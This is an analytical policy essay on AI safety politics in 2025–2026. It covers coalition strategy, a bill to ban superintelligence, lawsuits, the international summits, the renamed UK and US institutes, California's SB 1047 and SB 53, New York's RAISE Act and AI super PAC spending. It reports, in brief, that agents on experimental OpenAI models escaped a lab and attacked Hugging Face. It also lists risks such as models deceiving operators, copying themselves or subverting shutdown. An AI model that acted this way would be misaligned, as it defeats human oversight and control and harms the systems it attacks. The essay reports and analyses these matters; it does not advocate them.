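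Trippenbach and colleagues explain how public anger about present harms could lead to regulation of catastrophic risks. News of teenagers' suicides might make voters angry about chatbots, and legislators might respond with laws on safety testing before release, independent audits, liability and protection for whistleblowers. Regulators would hire people to enforce these laws, and could later use the same staff and powers to address catastrophic risks. The researchers concede that the process could stall at age limits or content warnings.

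The July attack suggests it could stall later than that. The models involved were experimental ones inside OpenAI, so a law requiring tests only before public release would not have covered them, though one requiring audits of internal research might have. Parents who want a safer chatbot have no particular reason to hold out for those audits, so someone else would have to.

Anton Leicht, a researcher and writer, opposes building a popular movement. He fears that AI safety will become an "omnicause" that takes up everyone's complaints and loses extinction risk in legislative bargaining. Moratoriums on data centres and child safety bills can attract supporters, but he doubts that they make good policy. He thinks the field's real assets are expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could ruin both. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become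 a mass movement?*, Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI, expects people who understand the subject poorly to overwhelm any such alliance, and gives quarrels over data centres' water use as an example.

The worry about credibility has some basis. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with Sherman about two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn the laboratories down. He later said he regretted the words. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had written about extinction risk, not wages or data centres, so the case counts against the narrow message about extinction at least as much as the broad one.

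Hoes and Gilardi tested the fear that talk of extinction crowds out present harms. Leicht's fear is roughly the reverse, and the history of population aid after Cairo gives it some support. But the population movement was already losing public interest before 1994, so continuing alone was also risky. It has been risky for AI safety too, whose quiet work with officials helped produce an American executive order that the next president rescinded.

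The later history suggests a middle course, in which campaigns give broad reasons for one narrow request. The sponsors of the 2012 London summit did this when they asked only for contraception, and funding grew for several years. The superintelligence statement has the same form. Felix de Simone, organising director of the protest group PauseAI US, similarly welcomes people with any concern about AI provided they accept the group's proposed solutions. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, sees a similar pattern in climate campaigning, where groups disagree about nearly everything except the need to slow warming. She is unsure whether people worried about AI could ever agree on one goal.

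### One bill, clause by clause

On 23 September 2026, eight days after the assembly in Washington, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill. The table covers their published summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

| Clause | Does it address catastrophe? | Does it address jobs or children? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on developing or deploying superintelligence | Yes, this is its purpose | No |
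| Pause on advanced AI until a regulator has rules and reviews in place | Yes | Only by delaying systems that might replace workers |
| Cabinet-level agency to monitor frontier systems and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities | Yes, including the ability to subvert shutdown commands | No |
| Up to 20 years in prison for people and a "corporate death penalty" for companies | Yes, by enforcing the ban and the pause | No |
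| International agreements and export controls against superintelligence | Yes | No |

Every clause of Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence is about catastrophe, so the wider coalition has not diluted the demand. The bill also weakens the claim that extinction risk can reach Congress only as part of a bill about something else. But the supporters named in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) are employees of AI companies, not union leaders or clergy. They include a researcher on OpenAI's safety staff and a Google DeepMind engineer who called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path. The bill offers unions nothing on wages or layoffs, so union members may not work very hard for it.

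Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports strong public support, but it appeared nearly two weeks before the sponsors unveiled the bill, so voters must have been judging a description of it. Some of them may be surprised that the bill's summary defines superintelligence as any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. A court might decide that products already on sale qualify.

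Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats have since won control, but President Trump could still veto it. If the bill advances, its sponsors will have to bargain, and companies will presumably fight the ban and the pause hardest. If Congress dropped both but kept the agency, only its duties to monitor frontier systems and remove dangerous capabilities would require it to work on catastrophic risk. Its general task is to protect the public from "the dangers of artificial intelligence", and officials could spend the whole budget on scams and companion chatbots and still fulfil that task. A broad coalition might trade away the two specific duties without much noticing.

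### The lawsuit of November 2026

On 12 November, four non-profits filed suit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. The plaintiffs are the consumer group Public Citizen, the Alliance for Secure AI, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's safety online. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

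They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law and argue that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's property, such as computer systems. They add that they have had to divert resources from planned work to deal with the threat, presumably to show a loss of their own that allows them to sue.

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) takes much of its evidence from the defendants. It quotes Altman's 2015 remark that AI will "most likely lead to the end of the world", the estimate by Anthropic's Dario Amodei of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". It also cites Anthropic's share prospectus, filed the same week, in which the company warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to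 cover a catastrophic AI incident.

Such warnings are good evidence that the companies knew of the danger, but weaker evidence of how large it is. Altman's remark is more than ten years old, and lawyers list even remote risks in prospectuses to protect companies from shareholder lawsuits. Still, the quotations are awkward for the defendants, because telling the court that their leaders were exaggerating would confirm critics' long-held suspicion that executives overstate AI's power to impress investors.

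The plaintiffs come from the broad coalition, but their complaint opens with cyberattacks, bioweapons and loss of control, not jobs or children. The headline of Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026) also mentions bioweapons and cyberattacks but not extinction. This framing is close to the weapons theme, which did better than existential risk in the 2025 test.

California's attorney general has sued OpenAI under the same law over the same July attack, but he gives a very different account of what went wrong. The non-profits say nobody knows how to control the technology, and they want companies to stop building it. The attorney general dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and says OpenAI carelessly used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. He asks for penalties and an injunction. If the courts prefer his account, OpenAI may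 have to pay penalties and secure its research systems, but all five companies can keep building more powerful models.

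## AI summits and the renamed government institutes

Governments began widening the subject of AI risk before the campaigners did. Since 2023 they have held four international AI summits, in Britain, South Korea, France and India, each with a joint statement for countries to endorse. They warned of catastrophic harm in the first statement and did not use the word "risk" in the fourth.

### The four statements

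Representatives of 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), they wrote that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through deliberate misuse or a failure of human control. They were most concerned about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology. The United States and China both agreed to this wording.

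Besides catastrophic risk, the Bletchley text covered fairness, privacy, bias and human rights, which governments listed among issues they called "critically important". But only severe risk came with a work plan, which included shared research, tests for dangerous capabilities and further summits. In the Cairo programme, by contrast, governments kept slower population growth as an aim but made nobody responsible for it.

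Ministers described the danger most precisely in Seoul in May 2024. Their statement, reproduced in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024), described two severe risks. A model might help a terrorist group make chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to identify thresholds beyond which a model would be too dangerous without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in France. But their statement also had separate chapters on safety, "innovation" and "inclusivity". China signed neither the ministers' statement nor the leaders' declaration.

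The thresholds planned at Seoul do not appear in the February 2025 Paris statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published. Signatories praised the first two summits for their work on safety, then moved on to affordable access, open models, energy use and jobs. They used the word "risks" once, about "information integrity". Business Standard reported that the United States and Britain refused to sign. The international scientific report on AI safety, also planned at Seoul and led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, did come out in 2025.

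A year later in New Delhi, governments endorsed a text that does not mention risk, harm or safety, though it has a short passage on "secure and trusted AI" (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). At Bletchley, governments had called deepening their understanding of the risks "especially urgent". In New Delhi, they noted that deepening their understanding of "the potential security aspects remains important" and recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". The text uses the word "voluntary" ten times in about two pages.

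The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) contains a revised draft that officials circulated nine days before the date on the final declaration. The two texts are almost identical, so nobody cut a warning in those nine days, though earlier drafts may have differed.

| Summit | Endorsers | African countries among them | Gravest danger named | US, UK and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
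| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | 3 | Catastrophe through misuse or loss of control | All three |
| Seoul, 2024 (ministers) | 27 countries and the EU | 3 | Help with weapons; models that evade oversight | US and UK |
| Paris, 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 7 | Risks to "information integrity" | China |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | 12 | None | All three |

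AI ethics lost ground along with AI safety, though the change can look like a victory for ethics. Governments mentioned bias by name at Bletchley but at none of the later summits, and in New Delhi they also stopped mentioning human rights. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026), a commentary from a digital research group, welcomes the New Delhi summit's attention to health, farming and education as a corrective to talk of existential risk, but criticizes the summit's text for lacking concrete mechanisms against systemic bias, misuse of surveillance or job losses.

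Economic development replaced both. Feminists had helped write the new programme at Cairo, so they could make sure it included their concerns. At the New Delhi summit, by contrast, DFRLab found that civil society and workers' organisations had no robust representation.

### What hosts, guests and companies wanted

Britain wanted to become a "global hub for safety research", as the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) put it in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), and a summit on severe risk suited that plan. France and India, which co-chaired the Paris summit, had different aims. In the Paris text, governments favoured open models, industrial recovery and less concentrated markets, which would help countries whose firms are trying to catch up with American ones.

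India was also building its own AI industry. techUK, a British trade association, describes subsidies for computer chips and money for start-ups, both meant to make India less dependent on foreign AI. Indian developers presented three home-grown models at the summit, including one that can hold conversations in 12 Indian languages over weak connections.

Poorer countries had good reason to support a wider agenda. A government with no large AI company can do little with an agreement on testing frontier models, but it could use cheap computing power, better internet connections and training. EnterpriseAM, a business newsletter, described the promise of shared computing as a roadmap for countries that want to build their own AI systems. Poorer countries had similarly pressed for economic help at the 1974 Bucharest population conference.

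In the text agreed in New Delhi, governments "take note of" a charter on access to AI resources and several platforms for sharing tools, but the text commits nobody to supply chips or money. The money came in separate investment pledges, which DFRLab puts at more than $250 billion. According to Fortune (2026), many people had hoped the summit would keep AI's benefits from going mainly to a few American and Chinese companies, and some of them left with mixed feelings.

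Companies gained customers, sites for data centres and official approval for voluntary rules. Their promises also changed. In Seoul, leaders took note of the companies' "Frontier AI Safety Commitments". In New Delhi, companies agreed to provide evidence on how people use AI and how it affects jobs (Global Government Forum, *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*, 2026). Labour ministries need such evidence, but it does not make a dangerous model safer.

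It is less obvious why the United States and Britain refused the Paris text and then accepted New Delhi's. The Paris text reaffirmed plans for a UN dialogue and scientific panel on AI, and it mentioned human rights and gender equality. India left all of this out, which probably made the New Delhi text easier for Washington to accept. A text that requires so little of its signatories can attract Russia, Iran and the United States together. Warnings of catastrophe cannot have been the obstacle in Paris, because the text there contained none.

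Severe risk therefore lost its place in the summit texts. That would matter more if the summits produced binding standards, but DFRLab points out that they were never set up to do so and that their useful results have been practical, such as the institute Britain announced around the Bletchley summit. Such institutes have budgets and staff, so they are better evidence of what governments still think is worth paying for.

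### Britain's institute

The institute grew out of a government taskforce with £100 million behind it, according to UKAuthority. In its founding paper of November 2023, DSIT planned four kinds of test for advanced AI systems:

- whether they help people commit cybercrime, acquire weapons or spread disinformation
- whether they harm society, for example through biased answers, manipulation or loss of privacy
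- whether their safeguards hold up against determined attackers
- whether they have abilities that could lead to loss of control, such as deceiving their operators or copying themselves

DSIT also made clear that the institute was not a regulator and would not decide whether companies could release a model.

On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, quoted Kyle as saying that the institute's work "won't change". It also announced that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and that a new team would study criminal misuse of AI with the Home Office.

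Kyle told MPs that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on", in a statement repeated in the Lords and recorded in UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). This is wrong as a description of the mandate. The founding paper included biased answers and systemic discrimination, and at the institute's launch the UK government promised to explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI. Kyle may have been closer to the truth about how staff spent their time. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, also said it had focused on security from the start, though he was defending the change.

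In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that his department dealt with bias through other programmes, including a competition called the Fairness Innovation Challenge. Work on bias therefore still received some government money, but it lost the institute's ability to test leading models before their release, which entrants in a competition generally don't have. The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports objections from several specialists, including Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society.

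Loss of control stayed on the UK AI Security Institute's agenda after the change of name. In the same letter, Kyle warned that risks might come not only from malicious users but "from the models themselves". In March 2026 a minister confirmed, in a written answer to a parliamentary question, that the institute was still researching the subject (Narayan 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). The institute's website lists alignment (whether systems behave as intended), control (how to oversee a system that does not) and autonomy (whether a system could copy itself or evade attempts to stop it) as part of its work.

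This work has grown. The UK AI Security Institute reports that by February 2026 the Alignment Project, a grant programme it runs with outside partners, had £27 million and was funding 60 projects. A separate £5 million fund also covers alignment and human oversight, although Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* introduces it as a national security programme.

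Some of the institute's research on social harm also continued under new names, though its work on bias did not. "Human influence" covers the old questions about manipulation and persuasion, and "societal resilience" covers the disruption AI might cause in hospitals, transport or financial markets. *Strengthening AI Resilience* lists 20 outside projects on such problems, with grants of up to £200,000 each. Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist who joined the institute to lead its work on societal impacts, is still a research director there.

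About eight months after the taskforce began, the UK AI Safety Institute had 23 technical researchers. It now has more than 100. In its 2025–26 annual report, DSIT credits the institute with testing more than 30 advanced models and publishing its first report on trends in frontier AI. The institute's testing software, Inspect, is free for anyone to use.

The institute's budget is due to fall. The institute advertises £66 million per financial year on its website, but DSIT (2025) plans to give it £66 million in 2025–26 and then £60 million a year until 2029–30, to "maintain current operations". If inflation is 2% a year, the £60 million for 2029–30 would be worth about £55 million in 2025–26 prices, a cut of roughly 16%. The department's total research budget is due to grow faster than inflation over the same period. A multi-year plan still gives the institute more security than annual budget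 negotiations would, but DSIT calls the figures a guide and reserves the right to move funds.

### The American centre

The US AI Safety Institute began under President Biden as part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. Its May 2024 strategy was based on two principles, which the US Department of Commerce summarised as "beneficial AI depends on AI safety" and "AI safety depends on science".

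In March 2025, before the institute was renamed, NIST revised its agreement with outside research partners, according to *NIST Updates Instructions for AI Research, Removing "AI Safety" Focus*. NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it wanted partners to have, and asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". The earlier version had encouraged partners to find and correct discrimination by AI models.

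On 3 June the commerce secretary turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists its new duties, which include making voluntary agreements with AI developers and testing for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". CAISI must also look for hidden vulnerabilities in rival countries' AI, assess international competition and resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. Lutnick said officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, but the department still gives national security as the reason for most of the remaining tests.

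Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Writing for an advocacy group that had supported the institute, MacKenzie called the change a continuation of the "core mission under a new name" in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Carvao (2025), in an opinion article republished by Harvard's Kennedy School, saw a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie's description fits the tests for weapons and cyberattacks, but Carvao is right about most of the rest, since loss of control is missing from the list and the centre now has to promote the industry it evaluates.

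The centre has had little money for either task, given the importance the government says it attaches to AI. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants the centre to do more, puts the centre's operating budget at $15 million and estimates that it needs at least $84 million, roughly what Britain's institute received in 2025–26 (at $1.30 to the pound). *NIST Receives $55 Million for AI Safety Standards and Research* (Almeida, 2026) gives only $10 million for CAISI in fiscal 2026, but it also mentions the AI Safety Institute as if it still existed separately, so its breakdown is doubtful.

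CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports that by November the centre still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and that its staff were answering to the White House. Answering to the White House may have made their work more influential, at a time when the administration was seeking access to leading models before release. But outsiders can no longer check that work, and a president who dislikes a finding can withhold it.

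Congress may yet make the centre more secure. In June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write CAISI into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Even if the bill passes, Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately.

The two governments kept different things:

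| Topic | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and discrimination | Dropped by the institute; other programmes continue | Dropped; NIST asks partners to reduce "ideological bias" |
| Manipulation | Continues as "human influence" | Only as foreign influence through rivals' AI |
| Loss of control | Continues, with more money for alignment | Missing from the list of duties |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Continues | Continues |
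| Cyberattacks | Continues, with much more attention | Continues |
| Fraud and child abuse images | New team | Missing from the list of duties |
| Foreign AI models | Tests models from any country | A main task |

Governments proposed the institutes' international network in Seoul to advance "the science of AI safety". It has also changed its name, to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

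### How cyberattacks strengthened the case

The word "security" gained substance in April 2026, when Britain's institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos and found that it could exploit weaknesses in computer systems. In February 2025 the word could have seemed a business-minded government's tactful substitute for "safety". Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, said many countries were "extremely interested" in learning from the institute, and announced plans to work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). In May 2026, when MPs raised AI's ability to find flaws in software, a minister began by praising the institute, as Westminster Brief records.

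The finding about Claude Mythos is easier for a finance ministry to act on than an argument about superintelligence. The institute can run similar tests on each new model and report which weaknesses the model exploited. Banks and hospitals already fear hackers, and governments already have agencies to deal with them. AI safety advocates had lacked anything as simple as the growth rates that population advocates could show to governments.

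The same tests also produce evidence about loss of control. A model that can break into computer systems for a criminal could use the same skill to escape from a laboratory, as agents running on experimental OpenAI models did in July 2026. The tests don't show whether a model would try, so the institute's research on alignment and control still matters. But money that officials approve for cybersecurity pays for part of the work on catastrophic risk, and the two sides don't need to agree about extinction first.

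But good tests are getting more expensive. In July 2026 the institute warned that low-budget evaluations can make a model look less dangerous than it is, because a model may succeed at an attack it had previously failed when given more computing power. "The most informative evaluations may be expensive", it said, as quoted in MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). An institute with a flat budget will have to test fewer models or test them less thoroughly.

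### What a security frame leaves out

A security agency looks for attackers, but when a bank's software turns down black applicants more often than white ones with the same income, the cause may be bad design rather than an attack. Officials can reasonably give that problem to a financial or equality regulator, but they then have to make sure the regulator has the skills and access to examine the model.

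Unemployment fits no better with the purpose of a security institute. In September 2026 the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to the institute's director that it had waited almost two months for an answer to its request for a meeting, which it needed for an inquiry into AI and the future of the workforce. The institute then offered a date when MPs were away, though this may just have been poor scheduling.

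The frame also focuses officials' suspicion on criminals and rival states, which gives them less reason to ask what their own police or intelligence services might do with AI. AI ethics researchers have long worried about state surveillance, and some safety researchers fear that a small group could use advanced AI to take power. A centre whose staff report to the White House is badly placed to investigate either possibility.

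For catastrophic risk, the more serious problem is the word "demonstrable" in CAISI's mandate. Staff can demonstrate that a current model writes working attack code, but not yet that a future model will resist being switched off. The mandate introduces its examples of risks with "such as", which leaves room for tests of deception or escape. A director who cared about those tests could probably run them, but the mandate doesn't require them, and the centre currently has no permanent director.

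Security can even become an argument for building more powerful models sooner. While people who fear losing control of AI may want every country to slow down, those who fear a rival's AI may conclude that their own country must stay ahead. CAISI's duty to secure American "dominance" of AI standards reflects this second line of reasoning.

The population movement also relied on a security argument, that overcrowded countries would turn to communism, and lost it when the Soviet Union collapsed. The evidence that AI can break into computer networks is far stronger than the evidence for that argument was. Political interest in AI hacking could still fade if software makers use AI to repair flaws faster than attackers find them. Better software would reduce some of the danger from a model its developers could not control, but not the danger that the model might manipulate people or help someone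 build a biological weapon.

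## Industry lobbying and AI law in the United States and Europe

Governments need a new law, or a broad reading of an existing power, to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. Summit statements and institutes' test reports don't give them that authority. California's legislators were the first to try to pass such a law, in 2024, and AI companies have been fighting over AI law ever since, increasingly with each other.

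### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 1047, a bill by the California state senator Scott Wiener, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored it. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported it, while OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Wiener's concessions included dropping a planned state agency and most of the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred.

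Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it regulated models based on their size and cost and ignored how people used them, so it would not cover a small model making decisions in a hospital. AI ethics researchers also want regulators to consider where a system is used, but most of the lobbying against the bill came from companies and investors.

Newsom then ordered an expert report, which appeared in June 2025. According to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*, it recommended protecting whistleblowers and making model development more transparent. Wiener rewrote a smaller bill, SB 53, which the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* describes as an attempt to turn the report's recommendations into law. Newsom signed it in September 2025.

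| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ training operations and $100 million in training cost | Over 10²⁶ training operations; the heaviest duties apply to developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Definition of catastrophe | Mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident |
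| Release of a dangerous model | Prohibited | Allowed, if the developer publishes its safety plans and risk assessments |
| Ability to shut the model down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

Supporters gave up nearly every provision that could have stopped a release. Late in the process, legislators also removed the requirement for outside audits, even as they broadened the definition of catastrophe. An analysis for the California Assembly describes an earlier version of SB 53 that would have required the audits from 2030, to give the auditing industry time to grow, and set the threshold for catastrophe at 100 people. Another Assembly analysis describes a later version that lowered the threshold to 50.

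In return, Wiener won a broader coalition. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and CalMatters lists among the bill's supporters both groups that fear AI could "go rogue" and the Service Employees International Union, which backed the bill even though it had no clause about wages.

The definition of catastrophic risk matters more than the modest penalties suggest. A risk counts as catastrophic only if it reaches the threshold through one of a few routes: expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight; or a model's escape from its developer's control. The statute therefore names loss of control explicitly, and a company cannot meet its duties by reporting on scams or biased answers, the way donors met the Cairo target with AIDS money. The law firm Goodwin (2025) notes some exclusions, including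 lawful activity by the federal government and harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

The threshold is still an odd measure of catastrophe. If a model acting without meaningful human oversight shut down hospitals in a cyberattack and 60 patients died, the incident would qualify, and the statute would put it in the same category as human extinction. Ten separate attacks that killed ten people each would not qualify, nor would a slow loss of human control in which no single incident stood out.

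SB 53 has an advantage over laws on testing before release because it also covers models that no customer has ever used, such as the experimental OpenAI models whose agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The statutory text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers risks from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model. But the law would have required OpenAI only to explain how it managed such a risk, not to convince anyone that the explanation was adequate.

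### New York and the RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act was similarly cut back, but after the legislature had passed it. The version passed in June 2025 prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the New York bill's standard for holding a developer responsible was narrower than California's, because the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on condition that legislators amend it to resemble SB 53. They dropped the prohibition and reduced the largest fines from $30 million to $3 million. New York kept a stricter deadline for reporting safety incidents, 72 hours compared with California's usual 15 days, and created an office to oversee developers.

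Two large states now had similar laws on catastrophic risk, which weakened the complaint that companies would face fifty conflicting sets of rules, at least for this kind of risk. The campaign to override the states continued.

### Overriding the states

In 2025 supporters of federal pre-emption, in which national law overrides state law, offered very little in exchange. House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into President Trump's budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order that told the attorney general to sue states over AI laws. The order also revived the idea of tying federal funds to state policy, which Congress had already declined to enact, according to Orrick's *5 Things to Know About Trump’s AI Executive Order* (2025). The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) reports that Trump had delayed and revised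 the order after a draft leaked and members of Congress, including Republicans, objected.

A president cannot repeal California's laws by executive order. Another law firm, DWT (2025), expected states to challenge any concrete step the administration took. The order's main effects were probably to make legislators in other states hesitate and to show Congress what the White House wanted.

By mid-2026 the terms had improved for AI safety advocates. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June proposal by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. It would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*).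 A safety group complained that the draft did too little about advanced AI.

That phrase would affect the two communities unequally. SB 53 and the RAISE Act clearly target model development, while a state law against biased hiring software targets model use and might well survive. Catastrophic risk would be covered by a national rule instead of state laws, which is a bad trade if the national rule is weaker or Congress fails to renew it.

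Senators then offered more in a September draft bill, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The draft would also override state AI laws, but it would give companies a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions, and let the government block unsafe models. This would restore at the national level much of what Wiener had lost in California. The draft did not commit anyone to a vote, and it was one of dozens of AI bills in Congress that month, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026).

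### Innovation, China and the "doomers"

Opponents of regulation have relied on three frames. The oldest is innovation, in which bureaucracy is the problem, regulators are to blame, and the remedy is to leave developers alone. The free-market think tank R Street quotes the administration's view of AI as "too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage." This frame suits start-ups better than large companies, because SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which can afford to publish a safety plan.

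Rivalry with China makes the same remedy more urgent. Industry used this argument successfully in the spring of 2026, when the White House was planning a 90-day government review of frontier models. R Street reports that industry leaders argued the review would slow America relative to China, and Trump cut it to 30 days. But officials who see AI as a weapon in a contest with China also have a reason to keep it from foreigners, and within two weeks of that decision the administration had used export controls against an American company.

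The third frame, which is about motive, presents people who warn of catastrophe as "doomers" and companies that agree with them as seeking regulatory capture, in which a firm shapes rules to burden its competitors. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of this in October 2025. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the computer scientist Yann LeCun and the policy analyst Adam Thierer blame Anthropic's warnings for the government's later action against the company.

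Sacks's charge resembles AI ethics researchers' suspicion of executives who warn of catastrophe, but those researchers want stricter rules for products already on sale, while Sacks wanted less regulation. The charge does not fit the events well. SB 53 exempts most small firms from its main duties, so it does little to protect Anthropic from smaller competitors, and the government's harshest action in 2026 was against Anthropic. A company can still prefer rules it helped to write, which is a reason to read Anthropic's proposals closely.

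### The election money

The industry's divisions are easiest to see in its political spending. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot coordinate with candidates), began in August 2025 with about $100 million. It supports light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife together gave another $25 million, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

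Public First, a rival network, wants stronger safeguards. Each network has one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a related non-profit that opposes federal efforts to freeze state laws without adequate national safeguards (WYSU, 2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic prohibits the use of its money for elections, though a donation that pays for a group's other work can free its allies to spend more on campaigns.

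AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats. They copied the cryptocurrency industry's method of raising a very large sum and using it to punish a few opponents as a warning to every other politician. One of them, Leading the Future, targeted Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman and co-author of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress.

| Race | Leading the Future and allies | Public First | Result |
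|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Over $8.1 million against Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | None listed | Graham lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
| Montana 1st District | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | None listed | Flint conceded |
| Florida 25th District | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
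| Nebraska, Senate | None listed | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won |

These are Sataua's figures, rounded. Sledge puts the two networks' combined spending on Bores slightly lower, at $21.3 million.

Leading the Future kept Bores out of Congress but did not get an opponent of regulation in his place. The winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future in New York and lost. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Fortune (2026) that Public First's side had wanted to be able to say it had elected "a vocal AI regulation champion".

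After June both networks became cautious. Sledge found that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October, and he suggests that the super PACs had noticed how unpopular AI had become. That month OpenAI's Sam Altman conceded that AI money in politics was clearly not working. In South Carolina, Democrat Annie Andrews called her opponent "Data Center Darline" and won. On the same day voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

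The election results do not show that voters endorsed AI regulation. In the closest races, most Republicans whom either network supported lost, but Democrats won both chambers that year, so the candidates' party explains these defeats at least as well as their donors do. In Florida, the candidate backed by the side favouring light regulation beat the safety side's candidate, but he was a sitting Democrat in a Democratic year. Ballot measures on data centres are as much about electricity, water and land as about AI.

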